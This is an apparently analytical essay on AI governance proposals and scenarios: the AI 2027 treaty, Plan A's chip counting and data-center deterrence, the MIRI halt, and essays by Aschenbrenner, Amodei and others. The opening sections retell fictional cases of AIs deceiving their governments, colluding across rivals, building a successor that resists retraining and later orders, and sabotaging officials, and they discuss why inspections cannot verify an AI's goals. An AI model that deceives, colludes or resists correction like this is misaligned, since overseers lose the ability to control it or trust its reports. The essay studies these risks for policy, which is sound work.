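In July DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer, perhaps through hints in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand. DeepCent-2 admits that it is misaligned and doesn't care about China. The two AIs divide the future according to their power, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

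The two AIs, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2, also write a decoy treaty for the public, which gives both countries practically everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, so only American officials know what they are agreeing to. The White House would struggle to warn Beijing even if it wanted to, because China wouldn't trust an American lie detector and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the Chinese ones.

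The two AIs don't trust each other either, so they agree on a way to enforce the deal:

1. They design Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, whatever later orders it receives and however anyone tries to retrain it.
2. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that show signs of tampering.
3. Over several months both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, starting with the most important ones, while international monitors watch.
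4. Once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own infrastructure.

If a country breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete, for example, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Consensus-1 will search for hidden chips afterwards, so nobody needs to find them all first.

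This solves a long-standing problem in arms control, because a government can't simply change its mind and leave the treaty. Beijing signed to protect itself, but Consensus-1 enforces the secret terms, which the Chinese government has never seen. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The treaty thus helps remove the government in a bloodless coup, which is followed by elections.

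### The same treaty between two misaligned AIs

The race ending also includes a deal negotiated by AIs, in 2029. After an arms buildup that horrifies the rest of the world, the American and Chinese AIs propose replacing themselves with Consensus-1, which they say wants America, China and everyone else to flourish. America ceremoniously replaces the chips that run Agent-5, again under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between two misaligned AIs that would rather not fight each other. It inherits goals from both and has no rival.

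Human officials have almost no way to tell this treaty from a genuine one. Either way, they see attractive terms, a recommendation from an AI they trust, and inspectors' confirmation that the new chips are in place. The inspectors can establish which AI a chip runs, but not that AI's goals. Like the quiet month that reassured the Oversight Committee, successful inspections are weak evidence, because a sham treaty would pass them too.

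American officials in the slowdown ending have somewhat better evidence. Their AI descends from one whose thoughts people could read, and it openly accuses DeepCent-2 of being misaligned. The race ending mentions no such accusation by Agent-5, and an alert official might find its absence odd. But Agent-5 could easily fake a dispute if it thought that would reassure officials. Chinese officials in the slowdown ending are in as bad a position as both governments in the race ending, because their only interpreter of the deal is working against them.

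In an appendix, the AI Futures Project argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a written specification can also align one to a treaty. By the same logic, a government that can't tell whether its own AI follows its specification can't tell whether Consensus-1 follows the treaty either. Consensus-1 puts the treaty ahead of any later order, so officials who discover a mistake after the chips have been replaced will probably be too late to correct it.

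### Counting chips

Under Plan A, the United States and China each assume the other will cheat whenever it can. They base the deal on chips because people can count them without judging an AI's motives.

First, the two governments take control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of those countries. The governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do.

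Next, the two countries find the existing chips. Most are in data centers that are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Sales records help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of the existing chips.

Finally, each country moves its chips to licensed sites where the other's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. This equipment would take another year or two to develop. If it works, each side can see whether the other is training a forbidden AI.

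Suppose China has hidden all of the missing 1.5% and is secretly using it to build a military AI. *AI 2027*'s rule of thumb is that a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous computing power does research about 5% as fast. With 1.5%, a year's work would take about 67 years (1 / 0.015).

Better algorithms could make that far shorter, because they let fewer chips do the same job. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If a hidden project got the benefit of that trend, its chips could soon train a system that once needed all the world's chips. It would take

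log(67) / log(3) ≈ 3.8 years.

Plan A therefore slows algorithmic progress and relies mostly on additional computing power to advance AI. On that basis, the AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The treaty gives countries roughly that much time, which they have to use to make AI safe.

A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still ruin Plan A. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objects that the plan requires companies to publish their algorithms, and wants Chinese and American officials to supervise secret research instead. Another participant replies that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it on hidden chips. The deal would survive only if both governments were too afraid of misaligned AI to cheat, even when they could do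 so undetected. The first reader largely agrees, and puts the probability of human extinction within three years of such a discovery at 95%, even if only the two governments had the algorithm.

### Data centers within the rival's reach

Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it, so *AI 2040* has each country build its new data centers where its rival could capture them, which is meant to make cheating pointless. America builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada.

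If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China destroys them to keep America from having them. In Mongolia, China moves to seize the American data centers, and America destroys them. Both countries lose the computing power they have built under the deal, and neither has to bomb the other's home territory. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. This arrangement is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

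Plan A would need Canada to agree to host Chinese data centers. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reader named Kyle Corbitt can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of them, especially if the main reason for choosing Canada is that America could easily attack them there. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, as long as Canada earns enough from it.

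Tom Davidson makes a more serious objection in Forethought’s *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). Under the deal, countries hold back software while they build enormous data centers. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, a collapse of the deal would have these effects:

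| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 | About 14 hours |

A country that cheated could also immediately use every published algorithm that the treaty had banned as too dangerous. Each country would know this about the other, so a government that suspected cheating might cheat first. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add little risk. If the risk were 10%, perhaps because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make it much higher.

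Compute destruction is the proposed answer to this problem, but Davidson doubts that it would work in time. Inspectors would have to notice a violation within days, perhaps while millions of AIs searched for holes in the monitoring. The rival would then have to act before the violator flew in troops to defend its data centers or copied its AI somewhere else.

Davidson worries most that leaders might choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to retaliate. But if America cheats and China responds by acting against American data centers, China loses its own data centers too. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

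Suppose a Chinese leader values survival with the economy intact at 100, survival without most of it at 60, and an AI takeover at 0. Even if destroying the active data centers removed the danger completely, it would be better than racing only if racing carried more than a 40% risk of takeover. It might not remove the danger, since America could have copied its AI already. It would also leave China further behind, because the two countries would have to rely on the older chips they keep in storage. America has ten times as many of these as China, but less than twice as many chips in the active data centers.

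Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but an AI would then make the most important decision in the treaty, and a false alarm could wreck the world economy.

Davidson's preferred alternative is to start by banning new data centers while letting software improve slowly. Countries could build more data centers later if needed, whereas they would be very reluctant to demolish expensive ones. But better software may produce AIs whose thoughts people can't read, and software secrets leak more easily to hidden projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

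### Handing over the nuclear weapons

In Plan A, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as able as top human geniuses. These AIs then spend years working on alignment under heavy guard. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". This covers whatever could end civilization or break the treaty, above all nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still run ordinary policy, but the AIs refuse to go along if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear launch for no reason.

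The argument for the handover is that once AIs are trustworthy, people become the greater danger. Human leaders can start wars, cheat on treaties or let them lapse, and a longer pause gives them more chances to do so. After the handover there is much less reason to hurry. Superintelligence arrives soon afterwards in the story, but Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that this is for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs ask for that long.

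An unprovoked launch is an easy case. A harder one is when a president believes that missiles are on their way and orders retaliation, but the AI thinks the radar is faulty. The arrangement is meant to let the AI's judgment prevail, so the president has no way to overrule the AI if it is wrong. The line between sovereignty and policy could also cause disputes. Leaving a treaty is normally a policy decision, but under Plan A it might be what the AI is supposed to prevent.

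The aligned AIs in *AI 2040* resemble Consensus-1 in that both disobey governments to keep the peace. Alexander expects countries to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to settle conflicts through economic bargaining that people can't understand. The main difference is that people in *AI 2040* have longer to check their AIs. Safer-4 is three months old when it negotiates the treaty in *AI 2027*, while researchers in *AI 2040* have most of a decade, without a race, to look for the mistakes that OpenBrain's safety team had no time to find.

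### A halt that needs no AI advisors

The MIRI draft proposes not building advanced AI, so the question of when to trust it doesn't arise. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

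Scher and colleagues rely mostly on familiar methods. Intelligence agencies and police would locate chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, with inspectors physically present at first. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then any other measures needed to disrupt their projects.

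The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, whereas Plan A makes such research public. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and no government could or should monitor them all. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to interview.

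The halt might last for decades, until researchers had been solving alignment problems for years. They would have to do so without the genius-level AIs of Plan A. Scher and colleagues think relying on such AIs would be an irresponsible gamble, because the early ones might be misaligned or not clever enough to help. *AI 2040* raises the concern that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so, before anyone had solved the problem. But one of its authors, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, calls a shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

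Officials enforcing the MIRI draft wouldn't have to trust an AI's advice, but they would have to act before an AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that, limits on training wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would take far more intrusive inspections.

### Whether China would agree

Each of these agreements needs China's consent. In *AI 2027*, China repeatedly asks for a slowdown because it is losing, and America refuses. *AI 2040* predicts that China would accept Plan A for similar reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the argument, China shares America's fears about losing control of AI and disrupting society, and would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind.

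Many readers doubt that China would agree. "China would never do it" is second on Mowshowitz's list of the ten most common criticisms, after the same complaint about America. He answers both by saying that people who think so should start working on an alternative. That is a fair challenge, but it gives no reason to expect China to agree.

Whether a tie is attractive depends on what each country expects from a race. Suppose America would win 80% of the time and China 20%, and the winner gets everything, worth 100. If there is no risk of disaster, racing is worth 80 to America and 20 to China. Any deal that divides the same 100 leaves at least one of them no better off than it would be by racing.

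Now suppose that racing has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster for everyone. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to America and 0.7 × 20 = 14 to China. Both would gain from any deal that gave America between 56 and 86 and China the rest. China could therefore rationally accept a deal that kept it behind, while America would reject an even split because it would get only 50.

Although Plan A is described as a tie, it would leave America with more computing power than China. According to Forethought, America would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. If power were proportional to computing power, America would have about 64% of the two countries' combined power, a split both would accept in this example. But China would also get all the published algorithms, so Davidson worries that it could win a later race and that a single dictator might end up ruling the world.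 America might therefore be less willing to sign a deal that made China strong enough to sign willingly.

The example also shows that agreement depends heavily on fear of AI. If Chinese leaders thought disaster was very unlikely and expected to overtake America within a few years, they would have little reason to accept permanent second place. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and a lead that small is hard to preserve in any treaty. They argue that both governments would agree to a halt once they understood the danger, but concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. Their draft treaty openly gives up America's lead, which could make it easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

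## How strategy essays expect governments to act

Strategy essays must still rely on assumptions about how soon officials will notice a danger, whose advice they will take and how well they will carry out a plan, even without a fictional president or committee.

### A government that wakes up late

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to neglect advanced AI until it has almost arrived and then to take charge of it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the mood in Washington will turn somber around 2026 or 2027. By 2028 the leading companies will have merged, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. Congress will pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

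Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with AI companies without necessarily nationalizing them. The arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the owners of large datacenters. The contract that creates the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is similar, but Aschenbrenner wants more outside control. He notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials.

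Aschenbrenner thinks a startup could never keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should personally command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also expects the government to face terrible choices. For example, alignment tests on a new system might give ambiguous results, and a three-month delay would help researchers understand them. But intelligence agencies might also report that China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks a company under commercial pressure would do worse.

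The AIs in this plan do research, strengthen computer security and invent defenses against new weapons, while people make the hard decisions. But those people would depend on AI researchers to interpret the alignment tests, so, like the officials in *AI 2027*, they would have trouble judging whether to believe that interpretation.

### The comparison with early 2020

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast that the US government will suddenly start taking AI seriously largely on Covid. In late February 2020 he despaired because infections were growing exponentially and almost nobody took them seriously. New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. The response was late and crude, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He expects a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons,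 to have a similar effect.

The comparison with Covid-19 shows that a government's inaction in one month is a poor guide to what it will do in the next. It is less helpful for predicting whether officials would recognize the danger from AI, because by mid-March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing and anyone could count the deaths. Evidence that an AI is misaligned might look more like the researchers' memo in *AI 2027*, which sensible people could read in different ways. A major cyberattack would be clearer, but officials might respond by improving security without concluding that the AI itself was untrustworthy.

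The speed of the 2020 pandemic response also varied a lot with the task. Governors and mayors ordered most of the shutdowns, and Congress spent money, which it already knew how to do. But the federal government struggled with the technical job of producing tests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in February, and the country was short of tests for weeks. Running an AI project would also be technical work, more like making the tests than sending out checks.

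Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to speed up vaccines, is a better precedent for Aschenbrenner's argument. It worked through contracts with private companies, and regulators authorized the first vaccines about seven months after it began. But several companies already had promising designs when it began, and clinical trials were an established way to test whether a vaccine worked, while no equivalent test exists for a superintelligence.

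A late response also does more harm with AI than in a pandemic. A lockdown that starts three weeks late still slows the virus, but a security program that starts after China has copied the best model can't undo that. Aschenbrenner recognizes this and would much rather the government stepped in a couple of years before the intelligence explosion.

His second historical comparison, the Manhattan Project, suggests a much slower response. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939. A committee met, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the Americans ignored a British report for most of 1941. The full-scale effort began that December, 28 months after the warning. If a similar warning reached the White House in January 2027, a response would begin within weeks at the pace of 2020, but not until May 2029 at the pace of 1939. Aschenbrenner expects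 the intelligence explosion to be underway by then.

The essay may also have made its own forecast more likely. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), it brought the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and a commission that advises Congress on China has formally recommended one. Aschenbrenner isn't a disinterested observer, since he founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI.

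Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of the AI project and argues that it should. His prediction could be right even if the government ran the project badly, but that would weaken his case for government control. He trusts the government over a company chiefly because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. Yet he also says that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without any employees, because AIs would have replaced them. Likewise, a president whose army consisted of AIs wouldn't need the generals' cooperation. To keep that restraint, the government would have to design the AIs to refuse illegal orders or keep enough people in positions where they could refuse.

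### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants democracies to lead, but he has written much more about how they might abuse their power. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) described what could go right with AI and proposed an "entente" in which democracies control the supply of advanced chips, gain a military advantage, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that cooperate. He also hoped AI would improve everyday government, for instance by helping citizens get every service the law entitles them to.

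In January 2026, Amodei published a darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine being a national security advisor when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears, all thinking ten times as fast as humans. A government that controlled such a country could ask it for strategic advice. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. He wants democracies to have one, but worries that it could also help a leader use surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons more effectively.

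In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei worries most about China's Communist Party using AI to seize power, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, though he finds it awkward to include his own industry. Democracies have rules against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but those rules work partly because breaking them takes the cooperation of many people, and with AI a handful might be enough. He would let democracies use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He finds it harder to draw a line for strategic advice from AI, which has obvious legitimate uses, and suggests close scrutiny, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

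By June 2026, Amodei had more specific proposals. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that it can take Congress several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to what he calls the "country of geniuses". He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models before release, and the government to be able to block any that pose an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. Autonomous weapons would have to obey courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and a panel of judges might hold an off switch. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, courts play no part in controlling the AIs.

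He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to an AI at least as capable as the one the government is using against them. The rule would need to cover computing power too, because two sides using the same model could still get very unequal advice. If a shop owner were accused of tax fraud, for example, the tax agency might have a thousand copies of the model study the accounts for a week, while the owner could afford one copy for an afternoon.

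Amodei's foreign policy proposals require more self-restraint from governments than his domestic proposals assume they will show. Members of his proposed coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. It is hard to see who would enforce this condition if the worst offender were the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

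Amodei's plan also needs democracies to use their lead well. He thinks halting AI is impossible because autocracies would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. He would instead deny autocracies chips for a few years and let democracies "spend" the extra time on safety. A government could just as easily use that time to get further ahead, as the president does in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

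*The AGI Entente Delusion*, by Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, rejects the entente strategy even from the standpoint of American national security. Tegmark argues that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever wins the race could lose everything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei's January essay narrows the options it considers. Amodei criticizes those who say AI will inevitably seek power for treating a general argument about incentives as proof, but his own case against a slowdown is also a general argument about incentives. He may be right that countries would cheat, but to show it, he would have to explain why chip inspections like those in *AI 2040* and the MIRI draft treaty couldn't catch them.

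### Decisions that come before the advisor

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against waiting for superintelligence before dealing with coups, treaties and weapons. The argument for waiting is that an aligned superintelligence can work out what to do about them, and that if it is misaligned, nothing else will matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, and that some of the most important decisions would come before anyone had a superintelligence to consult.

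"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how fast AI-driven change might feel with a thought experiment in which the last century happens ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

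MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why a later, wiser advisor could arrive too late:

- **The damage may already be permanent.** A politician or executive could use a moderately capable AI to seize power. The superintelligence that followed would belong to that person, so nobody else could ask it to restore the old government.
- **People and institutions take time.** A treaty or a new agency can take years to set up, and a president elected before the intelligence explosion may still be in office when it ends. Officials who have never studied the subject might not learn it quickly enough to use good advice.
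- **Early rules can last.** They expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Some bargains are possible only while the winner is unknown.** The United States and China could promise now to share power whoever gets superintelligence first. The winner would have little reason to make that promise afterwards.

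A deal to divide the world's resources can benefit both countries only if they sign it before the race is decided. Suppose America has an 80% chance of winning everything and China has a 20% chance, and each values a share of the resources at the square root of that share, because the first resources matter most. A guaranteed 80% is worth √0.8 ≈ 0.89 to America, compared with 0.8 for the gamble, and a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 to China, compared with 0.2. Both should therefore sign a deal that guarantees them these shares. But if America waits and wins, it has everything, worth 1, and signing would reduce that to 0.89. An advisor that arrived after the race could no longer show America that it would gain from signing.

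Some strategy essays argue that governments should start using AI for decisions well before an intelligence explosion. Useful tools would include forecasters, programs that check claims during a debate, policy advisors, and tutors for politicians. When these essays were written, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could change their purchasing and privacy rules, arrange secure access, and train staff now. Even a few months' head start might matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion.

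Another proposal is to agree beforehand on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, such as AIs doing half the work of machine learning researchers. That would be clearer than the trigger for the shutdown plan in *AI 2027*. But the companies would measure how much work their AIs did, so the government would need a way to check their figures.

Early tools also carry risks. Staff at OpenBrain grow less skeptical of Agent-3 because its short-term advice is good, and officials who trust an honest early advisor could likewise come to trust a dishonest successor. A loyal advisor could also help an ambitious politician play opponents off against each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want companies to decide in advance how an AI should respond if, say, a president gives it an order that may violate the Constitution, and how sure of a violation it must be before it refuses.

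The case for early tools assumes that officials will listen. Its proponents admit that politicians already choose advisors partly for loyalty and ideology, and that people who fear AI persuasion may become less willing to accept good arguments. If officials don't listen, better forecasts would achieve little. Some of the proponents' other proposals would still help, such as spreading datacenters and chip production across several democracies, because those don't require anyone to take advice in a crisis.

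### Rivals who would sabotage each other

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They assume that rival governments will be alert and ready to use force. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

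The AI Safety Newsletter explains why countries would threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. A country that builds superintelligence could threaten all its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the threat of sabotage alone might be enough. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes the sabotage as cyberattacks on datacenters or even physical strikes on chips and power supplies.

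If this is right, Aschenbrenner's national project could provoke an attack before it produced anything, and *AI 2027* portrays China as strangely patient. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a race for dominance. They combine deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing with China economically and militarily.

Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that everyone would notice a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, officials have to act before the danger exists, on the basis of spies' reports, satellite pictures and perhaps the judgment of their own AIs. Say that a rival has a 5% chance of making a real bid for superintelligence in any given year. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. The chance that an alarm is real is then

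(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late. If the rival's AI was improving slowly enough, the government could investigate first or begin with a small cyberattack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts their strategy, and governments can only make the situation more or less stable. That is a good reason to agree on warnings and limits beforehand, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. If a rival could hide its project or rebuild quickly, the threat would no longer deter it, and the two countries would be racing again.

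### States that stop needing their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their governments without a coup, a decisive meeting or a sudden leap in AI ability. Governments look after their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and because citizens can strike, resign or refuse orders. As AI takes over this work, governments have less need to look after them.

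If 70% of a government's tax revenue depends on people's work, a strike that stops a tenth of that work costs it 7% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies come to provide most of the revenue and people's work only 5%, the same strike costs 0.5%. People could still vote, but a government that wanted to ignore them or weaken elections would have less to fear from a strike.

Each step may be sensible, and an honest advisor could recommend them all and be right about their immediate effects. A tax office that uses AI makes fewer mistakes, and an army that refuses to use it may lose to one that accepts it. Countries and companies that kept people in charge could fall behind, so even leaders who saw the problem would be under pressure to continue. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, culture and the state influence one another. For example, as AI companies grew richer, they could pay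 for more lobbying and more persuasive media, and so win laws that made them richer still.

Amodei has the same worry, writing that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population. The worry also applies to the hopeful scenarios, such as *AI 2040*, where people living on the citizen's dividend get their income from a government that hardly depends on them.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they have a lot of political influence in many democracies even though most no longer work. But they live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves and who would resist if someone cancelled elections. The conclusion would be weaker if countries protected voters' power before their economic power disappeared, for instance by keeping humans in the courts and the police. Countries would probably have to do this together, because competition pushes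 them to automate.

### Slow adoption and ordinary institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs around them. Safety rules slow adoption further in medicine, transport and other areas where mistakes can kill people.

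In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, regulators, courts and company managers deal with AI's problems as they appear, and officials don't need an emergency committee or a treaty on superintelligence. Many people's jobs become supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for a wide range of accidents and attacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved organizations, partly because that would concentrate power and create the kind of single point of failure described as a risk in the other essays.

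They also made two predictions relevant to AI advisors. They don't expect AI to do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting now looks doubtful, given how well AI already forecasts. The one about persuasion has held up better. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people to change their opinions or sign a petition, but doing so wasn't against their interests.

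Amodei answers the general argument about slow adoption in his discussion of jobs. He agrees that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but says this "merely" buys time. He says businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that startups will help the slow ones or replace them. This prediction comes from someone who sells AI to businesses. Adoption by businesses may not matter most here, however, because an intelligence explosion could begin inside a single company, where the researchers who build the AI are also its first users. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AIs still have to learn from the outside world, and that a clever system in a laboratory has little power until people grant it.

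Very few people could be needed to give AI some influence over government decisions. A hospital system has to retrain thousands of staff before AI changes how it works, while a president can start asking an AI for advice immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse found restrictions on AI use in sensitive government offices that would slow this down, and they want governments to lift these restrictions so that officials have good advice in time. The same restrictions would also have delayed Agent-5's access to the cabinet in AI 2027.

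## How much time leaders have

Governments usually need weeks to agree on what to do with advice, however quickly it arrives. How much those weeks matter depends on how fast AI is improving. *AI 2027* has to assume both how fast AI improves and how fast politicians act.

### A thirty-day review at three speeds

In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the White House in February 2027, when it makes algorithms improve 3 times as fast as they would without AI. Agent-4 raises this progress multiplier to about 50 in September, and in the slowdown ending Safer-3 reaches 200 in February 2028. At these rates, if the president ordered a 30-day policy review at each point, algorithms would improve during the review as much as they would without AI in 90 days, about 4 years and about 16 years, respectively.

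| System | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress during the review | Overall progress during the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 3 | 90 days | 60 days |
| Agent-4 | 50 | About 4 years | About 2 years |
| Safer-3 | 200 | About 16 years | About 8 years |

The last column is lower because the multiplier doesn't apply to computing power.

Reviewing Agent-2 would be ordinary government work, but by the time anyone read a review of Agent-4, the system it described would be badly out of date. Even OpenBrain's researchers struggle to keep up in June, when the multiplier is only 10. They wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, and when they suggest an experiment, the AIs often reply that they tried it three weeks ago and it looked unpromising. An official who gets a monthly briefing would be much further behind.

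Some parts of a review would stay useful longer than others. Measurements of Agent-4's hacking ability might be useless after a month, but the arguments about who should command the AIs would hardly have changed. A slow committee could therefore start with questions like who should be in command and leave the measurements until the final days.

The AI Futures Project warns that diminishing returns would end such a run early. At 200 times the ordinary speed, AIs would get through five to ten years' worth of improvements in 9 to 18 days. Safer-3 would then not make the full sixteen years of progress during the review unless it found a new approach with more room for improvement. This doesn't help the president much, because even if progress stopped before the review ended, it could stop at a level far beyond anything the reviewers had considered.

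A government can also gain time by using a slower AI. When OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1 in the slowdown ending, the multiplier falls from 70 to 20. A 30-day review then spans about 20 months of algorithmic progress instead of almost six years. This lasts only about three months, until Safer-3 arrives.

### Quick orders and slow agreements

The authors could extend trends in computing power to estimate how fast AI would improve, at least at first. They had no comparable trend for how fast a White House merges companies. These are the main decisions in *AI 2027* and roughly how long each takes:

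| Decision or task | Who has to cooperate | Time in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a response to the memo on nationalizing OpenBrain | The president | Less than a month |
| Require security clearances for staff | The Defense Department and OpenBrain | Two months |
| Create the Oversight Committee and vote on Agent-4 | The White House and OpenBrain | Less than a month |
| Close five rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain | The president and company leaders | About a month |
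| Agree on a treaty with China (slowdown ending) | Both governments | 11 months from China's first approaches |
| Convert car factories to make robots | Factory owners, suppliers and workers | About five months |
| Replace both countries' AI chips | Both governments and the chip factories | Several months |

The fictional government acts within weeks when the president needs only people he can command or pay, but takes most of a year when he needs a rival's consent. The pattern is believable, but the individual durations could easily be different.

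The quick merger has some precedent in American history. On December 26, 1917, President Wilson ordered the federal government to take over the country's railroads, and it took control two days later. But the country had already been at war for almost nine months, and in that time the railroads had tried and failed to coordinate on their own. Congress settled the terms of compensation the following March. A takeover can happen very quickly once a president orders it, but the argument beforehand takes much longer.

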